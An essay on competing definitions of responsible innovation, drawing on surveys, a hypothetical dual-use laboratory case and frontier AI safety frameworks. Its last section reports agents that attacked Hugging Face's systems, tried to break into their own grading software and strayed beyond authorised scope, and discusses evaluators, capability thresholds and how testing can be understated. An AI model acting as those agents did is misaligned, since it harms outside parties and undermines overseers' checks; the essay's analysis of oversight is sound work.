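Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Google, propose in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025) that companies divide the work of managing AI risks according to what each knows. If a bank uses an AI system, the developer knows more about how the system was trained, while the bank knows more about its inputs and outputs. They want the two companies to manage the risks together. This is a sensible way to assign tasks in advance, but a customer whom the bank wrongly refuses a loan still needs to know which company must correct the mistake.

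### Which values come first

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared developers with the people who use or are affected by their products. They surveyed three groups and removed people who failed attention checks, which left 516 of 743 people chosen to resemble the American population, 607 of 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks such as labelling data) and 140 of 175 AI practitioners.

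Each respondent chose the five most important values for an AI system from a list of twelve. Among the general public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers mostly agreed, though fewer of them chose accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often.

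Respondents then rated seven of the values in particular situations, such as a clinic that uses AI to predict disease or a streaming service that recommends films. Practitioners rated most of them lower than the public did, even after the analysis accounted for differences such as gender, education and politics. The gaps were largest for accountability (0.10), transparency (0.09) and privacy (0.08), on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1. Practitioners also rated fairness slightly lower than the public did, although they had chosen it more often. The two results are compatible, since someone who gives every value a lower rating can still put fairness near the top.

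The accountability result matters most here because the survey's description of accountability is close to the downstream-effects definition. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that an accountable system has clear attributions of responsibility and liability, that its developers and operators are responsible for its impacts as far as possible, and that people can appeal. Practitioners, who would have to answer for a system's effects, cared somewhat less about accountability than the public, who might suffer those effects. But the gap is only about a tenth of the scale, and the practitioners were far from a random sample. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 through Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at one large technology company.

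The other definitions hardly appear on the list. Sustainability and social good are related to using resources well, but a respondent could value both without thinking that AI talent should go to different problems. Inclusiveness is listed as a quality of the system, and a product can work well for disabled people even if its developers never consulted any. No value on the list concerns who holds power over AI.

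### What AI researchers say now

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about responsibility. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed replies from 4,260 of them, about 4%. The respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. The last column of the table matches several of the questions to one of the four definitions, but these matches are interpretations.

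| Subject of the question | What AI researchers answered | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to hold the people who create AI systems responsible for their real-world impacts | Two-thirds agreed that we should | Downstream effects |
| How governments should change their funding of AI | Much more support for healthcare and education than for military uses | Resource allocation |
| Whether the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities | A majority agreed that it does | Resource allocation, or refusal to gather power |
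| Whether companies may train models on any public text and images | 47% in universities and 43% in industry wanted companies to get the creators' explicit permission | Stakeholder engagement |

The first result surprised O'Donovan and his colleagues because developers often leave responsibility for a technology's effects to its users. It also seems to conflict with what the surveyed researchers wrote when asked what worried them most about AI. Nearly a quarter of the 3,718 answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only 3% mentioned irresponsibility by developers or users.

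Both results may reflect sincere views. A researcher can worry most about criminals and still think a company should answer for a model that helps them. She may also not count herself among "the people who create AI systems". Someone at a university who publishes a training method could easily take that phrase to mean OpenAI or Google, much as many NeurIPS authors thought ethics began with whoever applied their work. The question also leaves unclear whether creators should answer for harm nobody could have foreseen, and whether being "held responsible" means paying for it.

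Support for stakeholder engagement looks weaker. Requiring permission for training data gives writers and artists control over their own work, but no say in what a company builds. Only 0.1% of researchers, or about four people, mentioned the lack of public involvement when naming their greatest worry. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers wanted the public involved once a technology is in use, not while people are still choosing what to develop. They also tended to blame public attitudes on a lack of knowledge. Many of the academics in North Carolina's biotechnology focus groups had similar opinions.

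More evidence for the resource-allocation definition comes from a survey, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Asked which should take priority, 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% chose directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The answers show what members thought research should aim for, but not whether they considered colleagues with other aims irresponsible.

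Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and came closer than most to covering refusal as well. Strong majorities wanted AI safety research to get more priority and wanted institutions to review papers for possible harm before publication. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, such as logistics. They seem to have objected to a particular kind of harm rather than to military power as such, since that objection would have applied to logistics too.

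We should be careful with all these figures, because people who care about responsibility are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. Jack Stilgoe, one of O'Donovan's co-authors, helped devise the four dimensions of responsible innovation and has long argued for public involvement in research. The team reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as their main worry. But respondents could name only one main worry, so many others may have considered the risk serious. They also answered two years before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers.

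### Preventing harm and taking the blame

Members of the public give different answers about responsibility depending on whether the question is about the future or the past. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports that 41% of respondents in Britain thought an independent regulator should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, making this the most common choice. Respondents aged 18 to 24 were more likely than older people to choose the companies that develop AI.

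YouGov asked Britons who is most to blame when an AI system goes rogue. In every age group, between 55% and 58% chose the AI company. 8% blamed the government or regulators, and 7% blamed the company whose systems the AI had breached. Among people over 65, 21% blamed the individual researchers or engineers, compared with 10% to 14% in the younger age groups.

These answers are consistent. A person can want an inspector to check restaurant kitchens and still blame the restaurant for food poisoning. But a survey that asked only one of the questions could misrepresent whom the public considers responsible. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that AI researchers and members of the public disagreed about whose job it is to keep AI safe in use. This concerns forward-looking responsibility, and the two groups might still agree about whom to blame after an accident.

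In the YouGov survey, 64% of respondents thought that companies should be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause. This is strong support for the downstream-effects definition, although it is unclear from this figure whether respondents would make a company pay if it had taken every reasonable precaution. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66% of the British public supported close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation. Mentioning slower innovation makes this a better test of support than asking only whether regulation is a good idea. But most respondents do not run AI companies, so they would not be giving up any control themselves.

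The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, compared the views of the American public with those of 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. Experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. They could have meant quite different things by "responsibly", since one professor might have been thinking of dangerous products and another of companies that have become too powerful.

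Many other surveys are even less informative about responsibility. According to Quartz, the non-profit Just Capital found that 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the public expected AI to be good for society overall. Those answers don't show who people hold responsible, because an optimist may still want companies to pay for the harm they do, and a pessimist may think the duty falls entirely on governments.

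Researchers and companies increasingly use surveys to find out what the public wants from AI. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* by reviewing 44 papers and running a pilot in six countries. A survey ranks no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it gives respondents little chance to explain themselves. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) therefore used interviews to return to the subject of Jakesch's survey, asking people who build AI agents how they reason about ethical dilemmas and why they put some values before others.

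## What should happen when the definitions conflict?

An innovator, unlike someone ranking values in a survey, may have to act on one value at the expense of another. Suppose a laboratory has trained an AI model to predict how molecules behave in the body. The model would speed up vaccine research but could also help a poisoner design a toxin. A ministry offers to fund the laboratory for five years in return for exclusive control of the model. Patient groups want the laboratory to release it to everyone now. Outside experts want six months to test how much it would help a poisoner and to add safeguards. The laboratory can pay its staff for only four more months.

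### One laboratory, four definitions

Suppose that each month of delay leads to 40 deaths because vaccines arrive later. Releasing the untested model carries a 2% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or 200 expected deaths. Testing would cut the chance to 0.5%, or 50 expected deaths, and so prevent 150. But testing takes six months, and that delay would lead to 6 × 40 = 240 deaths. The laboratory should release the model now if it is responsible for every effect of its decision, but test first if it is responsible only for harm the model does and not for benefits that arrive late.

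The other definitions also have readings that disagree.

| Definition | What the laboratory should do | Where two readings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream effects | Choose the option with the best effects and answer for the harm | Counting deaths from delay favours release now. Counting only harm from the model favours testing first. |
| Resource allocation | Put the model, staff and money to work on the diseases that most need a vaccine | To save its own team, the laboratory should take the ministry's money. To save everyone's resources, it should refuse exclusive control, since other laboratories would spend years rebuilding the model. |
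| Stakeholder engagement | Hear from patients, experts and possible victims before deciding | If consulting them is enough, the laboratory still decides. If they share control, well-organised patient groups could outvote the experts. |
| Refusal of power | Turn down the ministry's condition | If responsibility means not yielding, the laboratory may keep the model to itself. If it means not gathering power, other institutions must share control. |

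A laboratory that can pick its definition of responsibility after seeing its options can therefore justify releasing the model, testing it, selling control of it or keeping it. It needs a way to settle the conflict that doesn't depend on which answer it prefers.

### Making effects basic

The laboratory could treat good effects as its only aim and everything else as a means to them. Consulting patients uncovers effects that researchers have missed, and refusing the ministry lowers the risk that a later government misuses the model. When the definitions conflict, the laboratory would compare the expected number of deaths under each option. This comparison can also reveal a better option. A three-month test that worked equally well would lead to 120 deaths and prevent 150, so the laboratory should ask the experts how much they could do in half the time.

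But a means loses its value as soon as it stops serving the end. If secretly selling the model to the ministry would save one more life than any open decision, the laboratory would have to do it, and the patients would have no grounds for complaint. The laboratory also makes the estimates itself, and its staff want to keep their jobs. If it had put the chance of an attack at 4%, and testing still removed three-quarters of the risk, the test would save 300 lives and be worth the full six months.

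A defender of this approach can reply that firm rules, such as never making these deals in secret, have the best long-term effects because people misjudge the numbers in their own favour. This is a good reply, but a laboratory that accepts it no longer settles hard cases by counting effects.

### Letting a fair procedure decide

*Responsible Innovation for Wicked Societal Challenges* (Wiarda, 2023) describes responsible innovation as a procedural approach, in which early deliberation shows which decisions people consider ethically acceptable when both the facts and the values are uncertain. In its strongest form, this approach treats any decision as responsible if the people affected accept it after a fair discussion. The people who would bear a 2% risk could then decide whether it is worth taking, so the laboratory would not have to decide for them.

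But the procedure can't determine who takes part or what counts as acceptance, so somebody must decide both beforehand. The patient groups have members and spokespeople, but no organisation represents the poisoner's victims, who could be anyone. If 70 of 100 participants vote for release, they accept a risk on behalf of the other 30 and of everyone who didn't take part. If acceptance has to be unanimous, one participant can delay a vaccine.

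Discussion may not produce acceptance. Wiarda concludes that responsible innovation encourages people to work together but also reveals how much they disagree. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) look back on two decades of public engagement and call it a "necessary but insufficient" part of opening up science. A fair procedure is a good reason to respect a decision, but it doesn't prove the decision was right.

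### Treating some duties as limits

The laboratory could instead keep all four definitions and treat a few duties as limits, which it must respect however much good it could do by breaking them. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in 1974. The laboratory might adopt three:

- It will not release the model until someone independent has checked whether it would help a mass killer.
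- It will not sign away its right to warn the public.
- It will not impose a serious, irreversible risk without first consulting people who can speak for those exposed to it.

The first limit rules out release today, and the second rules out the ministry's offer if control of the model includes control over what the researchers publish. The laboratory can then compare the effects of the remaining options.

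Sometimes the limits leave no acceptable option. The laboratory has money for only four months, so it can't finish a six-month test, and the limits forbid it to take the funding on offer or release the model untested. If it closes, its staff may rebuild the model somewhere less careful. Limits also don't adjust to the amount of harm at stake. The first limit would forbid an untested release whether each month of delay led to 40 deaths or 4,000. Most people would abandon the limit at some point, and they would then be weighing effects again.

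Van den Hoven (2021), a Dutch philosopher of technology, offers a partial answer. He argues that someone who has an obligation to do A and an obligation to do B also has an obligation to make sure they can do both. One of his examples is a bus that was sustainable but unsafe. The proper response there is to design a bus that is both safe and sustainable rather than to choose between safety and the environment.

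While the experts ran their test, the laboratory could follow this advice by keeping the model on its own computers and accepting requests only from vaccine researchers whose identities it had checked. If this restricted access provided three-quarters of the benefit, six months' delay would lead to 60 deaths instead of 240, well below the 150 that testing would prevent. The advantage would be smaller if a few of those researchers were dangerous. The laboratory could also offer the ministry priority use during an epidemic instead of exclusive control. But the ministry might refuse, and some conflicts have no such solution. An innovator who releases a dangerous product and promises to invent the safeguard later has met only one of the two obligations.

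### Dividing the duties

So far the laboratory has had to satisfy every definition by itself. Society could instead divide the duties, so that researchers warn, funders allocate money, officials decide what innovators may release, and companies pay for harm. Valdivia and Guston (2015) sort their recommendations similarly in *Responsible Innovation*. They suggest that universities and national laboratories set up centres to consider how research proposals might affect the law, inequality and the environment. They want the federal government to protect and support research while making it accountable to the public.

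This approach makes good use of each group's knowledge. A biologist can say how easily someone could make a toxin without having to decide how many deaths from delay would justify the risk.

However, it works badly when nobody can perform one of the duties. In the laboratory's case, the ministry is both the funder and the official and wants the model for itself, so no disinterested person is left to decide. No company sells the model yet, so nobody has the job of paying the victims. Sonck (2023), in *A framework to identify and coordinate responsibilities in industrial research and innovation*, warns of "responsibility dilution" among the many participants in a supply chain.

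Warnings can also go to people who have no duty to act on them. In *Making Responsible Innovation Matter*, Raman (2014) studied the history of research on bioenergy (energy from crops and other plant material). Researchers who promoted bioenergy had widely discussed the dangers of changing how people use land and of growing a single crop over large areas, but they had no power over either. Raman complains that writers on responsible innovation speak of shared responsibility, while in practice attention falls on researchers alone.

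One duty can weaken another. In *Varieties of responsibility*, Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand argue that holding innovators responsible for past product failures makes them less willing to learn about defects and to take responsibility for the future. If a company has to pay only for dangers it knew about, its lawyers may not want its researchers to look for them. Van de Poel and Sand think it would help to specify what innovators are responsible for. Strict liability would solve part of the problem, because staying ignorant would no longer save the company money.

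### Meta-responsibility

Dividing duties therefore creates another duty, to decide who is responsible for what and check that every duty has an owner. Bernd Carsten Stahl, who studies the ethics of computing, calls this meta-responsibility. Fondazione Bassetti quotes his 2013 definition: "a responsibility for the maintenance, development and coordination of existing responsibilities". He proposed it as a definition of responsible research and innovation as a whole.

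In a later paper, *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, Stahl gives the example of software that detects financial fraud. The developer is responsible for the quality of her work and may be best placed to notice if the software discriminates by race or gender. Her employer has to obey data-protection law and provide working conditions that let her do her job properly. A financial regulator sets and enforces requirements. These duties depend on one another. If the employer allows no time for testing, the developer can't look for bias, and a regulator's requirement to do so achieves nothing.

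Stahl argues that managing such a network requires three things. People must agree which technology, place and period it covers. They need technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and ways of keeping that knowledge current. The rules must be able to change as the technology does.

Individuals have a smaller version of the same duty. *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* introduces "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure one can fulfil one's other duties. If the laboratory's researchers have a duty to warn, they should not sign a contract that lets the ministry silence them, even if they have nothing to warn about yet.

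Sonck used case studies of companies making products from biological materials to turn meta-responsibility into a tool for project teams. The tool's questions help a team discuss four kinds of responsibility: care for values and norms, legal liability, accountability for effects, and responsiveness, which he describes as learning while doing. A team can find out early that its duty to make a profit conflicts with a duty to the environment, or that each partner thought another was handling a problem.

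The laboratory could begin by listing five duties: testing the model, paying for the test, deciding on its release, watching for misuse afterwards and compensating any victims. The experts have volunteered to do the testing. The ministry could pay for it, but can't credibly decide on release while it is trying to acquire the model. Nobody has agreed to watch for misuse or compensate victims. With the list, the laboratory can find these gaps while there is still time to fill them, rather than leaving a court to find them after people have died.

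Stahl does not say whether anyone must answer for the network as a whole. This is a serious omission, because nobody could end up responsible for checking it for gaps. A public body with no interest in acquiring the model, such as a biosafety regulator, would be a good choice for that job. Somebody would then have to check the regulator, and those checks must end somewhere, but publishing the list of duties and who holds them would at least let patients, journalists and rival laboratories see which duties were unassigned.

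Until somebody accepts a duty, it should stay with whoever can still stop the release, in this case the laboratory. This rule gives the laboratory a reason to quickly find others to take on the duties. It also allows duties to be divided while keeping a few firm limits. The laboratory would keep the model on its own computers during the test, take the ministry's money only if it remained free to publish warnings, and release the model only once someone had agreed to watch for misuse and pay for harm. If nobody would fund the project on those terms, the laboratory would have to give it up or transfer the model to an institution that accepted the same limits.

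### Is the disagreement a defect?

These arrangements would let people act together while they still disagreed about what responsibility is. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that disagreement about some concepts never ends and can still be reasonable. He imagined a sport a little like skittles, with no scores or judges, in which everyone agrees that the champion is the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on aim and another on spin, and each team's supporters call it the champion because they disagree about what playing well involves. Gallie thought people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way.

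He gave five conditions that define such a concept, and "responsible innovator" meets most of them easily. The phrase praises something with several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders, and new circumstances can change what deserves the praise. The fifth condition is that people know others use the term differently and defend their own use against theirs. This fits scholars and campaigners better than it fits some of the people in North Carolina's biotechnology survey, who may have learned how scholars defined the terms only when the moderators showed them.

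A word can seem to meet all five conditions when people are merely confusing two ideas. Gallie therefore added two more conditions, which justify continuing to use a contested concept. The first is that everyone must trace their use to an original example whose authority they all accept. The second is that it must be plausible that competition between the rival uses sustains or improves on that example's achievement.

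Responsible innovation has no such example. The scientists' pause before Asilomar is perhaps the best candidate, but its critics do not accept it as a model. For democracy, Gallie allowed a looser example, a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. A tradition of innovators who warned others, held back or refused an order might serve for responsible innovation, but people who define responsibility by how resources are allocated would find little in it of what they value.

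Some of the disagreement is confusion, as when one person uses "responsible" to mean that someone caused an outcome and another uses it to mean that they are to blame. But clearer wording will not settle a disagreement about whether faster vaccines justify giving one ministry control if people already agree that they are discussing the laboratory's duties.

Gallie thought that people who recognised a genuine contest would argue better, because they would see their opponents' views as a lasting source of criticism rather than madness. An argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert. Someone who cares only about effects might listen to the patient groups and start counting deaths from delay, without accepting that patients should have a vote. Gallie also saw a danger that people who learn they will never persuade their opponents may decide to crush them instead. He replied that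 people who want a quick victory rarely had much patience for reasoning anyway.

Researchers in other fields have used his idea to defend disagreement. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, argue that medical educators have largely wasted their effort seeking consensus definitions of their core concepts. Similarly, the editors of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* call responsible innovation a contested concept in *Responsible innovation scholarship*, their review of the journal's first ten years, which lists more than 60 related ideas and approaches, from open science to "slow innovation". They consider it vital to keep room for many of these, while encouraging debate about which are better.

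The laboratory has to act within four months, so it can't wait for a debate that journals may carry on for decades. Gallie noted that people often have to take a side before the argument is over. People who have to act together can agree on what "responsible" will mean for one decision, write it down and continue arguing about the word afterwards. The disagreement becomes a problem when nobody does this and each party assumes that the others share its definition.

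### A word everyone can endorse

That assumption is easy to make because nobody wants to be irresponsible. *The politics of buzzwords at the interface of technoscience, market and society* (Bensaude-Vincent, 2014) includes "responsible innovation" among the fashionable phrases that surround new technologies. In *Responsible innovation: Great expectations, great responsibilities*, Nerlich (2014) takes up Bensaude-Vincent's description of buzzwords as "hollow terms, with more hype than substance" and wonders whether researchers use "responsible innovation" mainly because funders expect to see it in grant applications.

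Both scholars also explain that a vague word can be useful because it creates what they call a "trading zone", where funders, scientists, officials and industrialists can talk to one another without spelling out what they mean. Ribeiro, Smith and Millar likewise point out in *A Mobilising Concept* that the phrase attracts resources even though people share no understanding of what it involves. If the scholars who promoted it had insisted on a single definition in 2011, far fewer companies and governments might have talked to them.

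All four parties in the laboratory's case could sign a statement promising to release the model "responsibly". Signing it might get them to negotiate, and the ministry might even agree to pay for the test. But suppose the ministry gains control of the model and classifies it as secret. The patient groups could accuse the ministry of breaking its promise, and the ministry could reply that secrecy was the responsible choice. Neither could prove the other wrong, because the statement did not specify who would do what.

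Vague language helps cooperation mostly at the beginning, when people need a reason to meet, but it weakens accountability later, when somebody has to show that a promise has failed. It also favours whoever controls the innovation, because they can act on their own reading while the others can only complain. The word "responsible" is therefore useful for inviting people to talk but too vague for an agreement. The laboratory's agreement should contain promises specific enough for outsiders to tell if the laboratory breaks them. The laboratory could promise to give nobody a copy of the model until the experts publish their results, to let its researchers report any danger they find, and to put a stated sum into a fund for victims before release.

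## Which definitions govern frontier AI research?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. Its developers have published many promises about their own conduct, and governments have added laws and agreements. All of these use the language of responsibility, so it helps to compare who judges whether a company has complied and what happens if it hasn't.

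### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Under such a framework, a company identifies dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them during development. If a model has such a capability, or the company can't rule it out, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further, for example by adding filters that block dangerous requests or by protecting the model better against theft.

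OpenAI uses two thresholds: a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full capabilities.

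These frameworks apply the downstream-effects definition in its forward-looking form. They cover very large harms that the company has anticipated, and contain little about compensating anyone afterwards. The company also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. The result can depend on how hard the testers try. For example, if the threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, a model might succeed 40% of the time with simple instructions but 55% after engineers have spent a month improving its tools. A company in a hurry could skip that month of work and truthfully report 40%, which is below the threshold.

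Anthropic's original framework included a promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The company dropped this unconditional promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

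These exceptions rest on the argument that if a company paused, someone worse would take over. But if three companies each promise to pause only when they are well ahead, and they are a few weeks apart, none of them has to pause, even if all three have built something they can't make safe. Such promises are weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

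In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Hugging Face had nothing to do with the agents' task, and that the agents also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. He acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

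These models were still being tested when they reached outside systems, so safeguards that apply only at release would have come too late. The incidents also exposed a weakness in judging innovators by actual effects. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks an equally disobedient group of more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. A developer that waited for serious harm before taking responsibility would learn very little from minor incidents that could have warned it.

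OpenAI acted on the warning. It paused some training in August, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October release, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

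These decisions are evidence that a company will sometimes give up money and time to prevent harm. But OpenAI decided when to stop and also decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained about having to make such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. A competitor could have used the pause to catch up.

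### What employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement about that competitive pressure, *Pacing the Frontier*. One copy lists 1,171 signatories. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development.

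This request is only for the ability to slow down, which is much less than asking developers to slow down now. Its supporters included people who could have slowed their own projects, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described the problem of many hands from the inside when he commented that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

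The signatories didn't threaten to stop work, whereas Google's employees effectively did in 2018, when some resigned over a military contract. The signatories' statement is therefore closer to the kind of warning Arthur Caplan wanted from innovators than to a refusal to yield.

In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. This account comes from Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of a later Axios article, which gives no figure for "many". The report suggests that some employees don't think the existing frameworks for establishing when a release is safe are sufficient.

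In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues considered how governments should respond to the July statement. They weren't certain that the benefits of slowing research would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. If slowing became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed that point would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. Their proposal is one of the few for frontier AI that rests on the resource-allocation definition.

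### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay went further than the July statement because it included a commitment from his own company. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
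3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, as one possible evaluator. An outsider who sees only a published safety report has to trust the company's description of its tests, but an embedded evaluator could find the 55% result that the company left out.

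He took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors have legal powers that the voluntary version lacks, and even they can fail to use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. An AI evaluator with no power to stop anything would have to rely on embarrassing the company, and the company could end the arrangement.

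By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the commitment but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators full employee-like access. Such access is expensive and inconvenient even for a company with no misconduct to hide, because it has trade secrets to protect. But the need for secrecy is a better reason to vet evaluators, as with other outsiders, than to exclude them.

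### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei proposed turning these voluntary steps into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI could do great good, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong.

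Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles he wants in a law for frontier companies:

- Companies would assess risks each time they began training or internally using a new frontier model, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
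- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't propose particular thresholds.

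The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. If building a successor takes 60 days, a company could produce about six generations a year without a wait. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 150 days and reduce that to between two and three. If AI sped up research enough to cut the building time to 10 days, a company could produce about 36 generations a year without a wait, but fewer than four with one. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when automated research is fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

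But the calculation assumes that nothing useful happens during the wait. A company could continue research with its older models and human staff. Someone would also have to decide which models are "much more capable" and which research counts as safety work. If a technique makes models both easier to monitor and better at long tasks, the company has an incentive to call it safety work.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also delayed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others,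 including several senior leaders of capabilities research. Moving them is a clear example of using scarce talent differently, although the company did it to reduce downstream harm.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Under a framework, meeting a threshold is supposed to change what a company does. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay and the 14-day rule are an adequate response, because Anthropic chose both the threshold and the remedy.

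Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects more broadly that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator with access to schedules and computing records could settle much of this doubt, if allowed to publish the findings.

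### Limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human capabilities, and they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. They argue that people might lose control of an AI that is far beyond their understanding, even if it shares human aims.

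*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while one that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2.

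Perplexity is a simple measure, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a limit by training the same underlying model to reason for longer. OpenAI published its own figures to help establish a common measure, but InfoCom, relaying a report by TechCrunch, points out that outsiders can't verify them. Altman and Brockman also propose other evaluations, and a limit would have to rely heavily on these.

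The table compares what each proposal would require.

| | Amodei, September | Amodei, November | Altman and Brockman, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Admit embedded evaluators, then agree on standards and pace | Assess, test and wait before training or using stronger models | Stay below shared capability limits until safeguards are adequate |
| Who judges | Outside evaluators at first, later companies and governments together | A government agency and the evaluators it licenses | Left open |
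| What happens on failure | Evaluators report it | The agency can block training, internal use or release | Left open |

The strongest statement about the public is in OpenAI's proposal, where Altman and Brockman say society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. But they don't propose a vote, a citizens' panel or any other way for society to decide. Until somebody does, the decision stays with companies and whichever officials they persuade. OpenAI has collected public opinion on how its models should behave, but not on this question.

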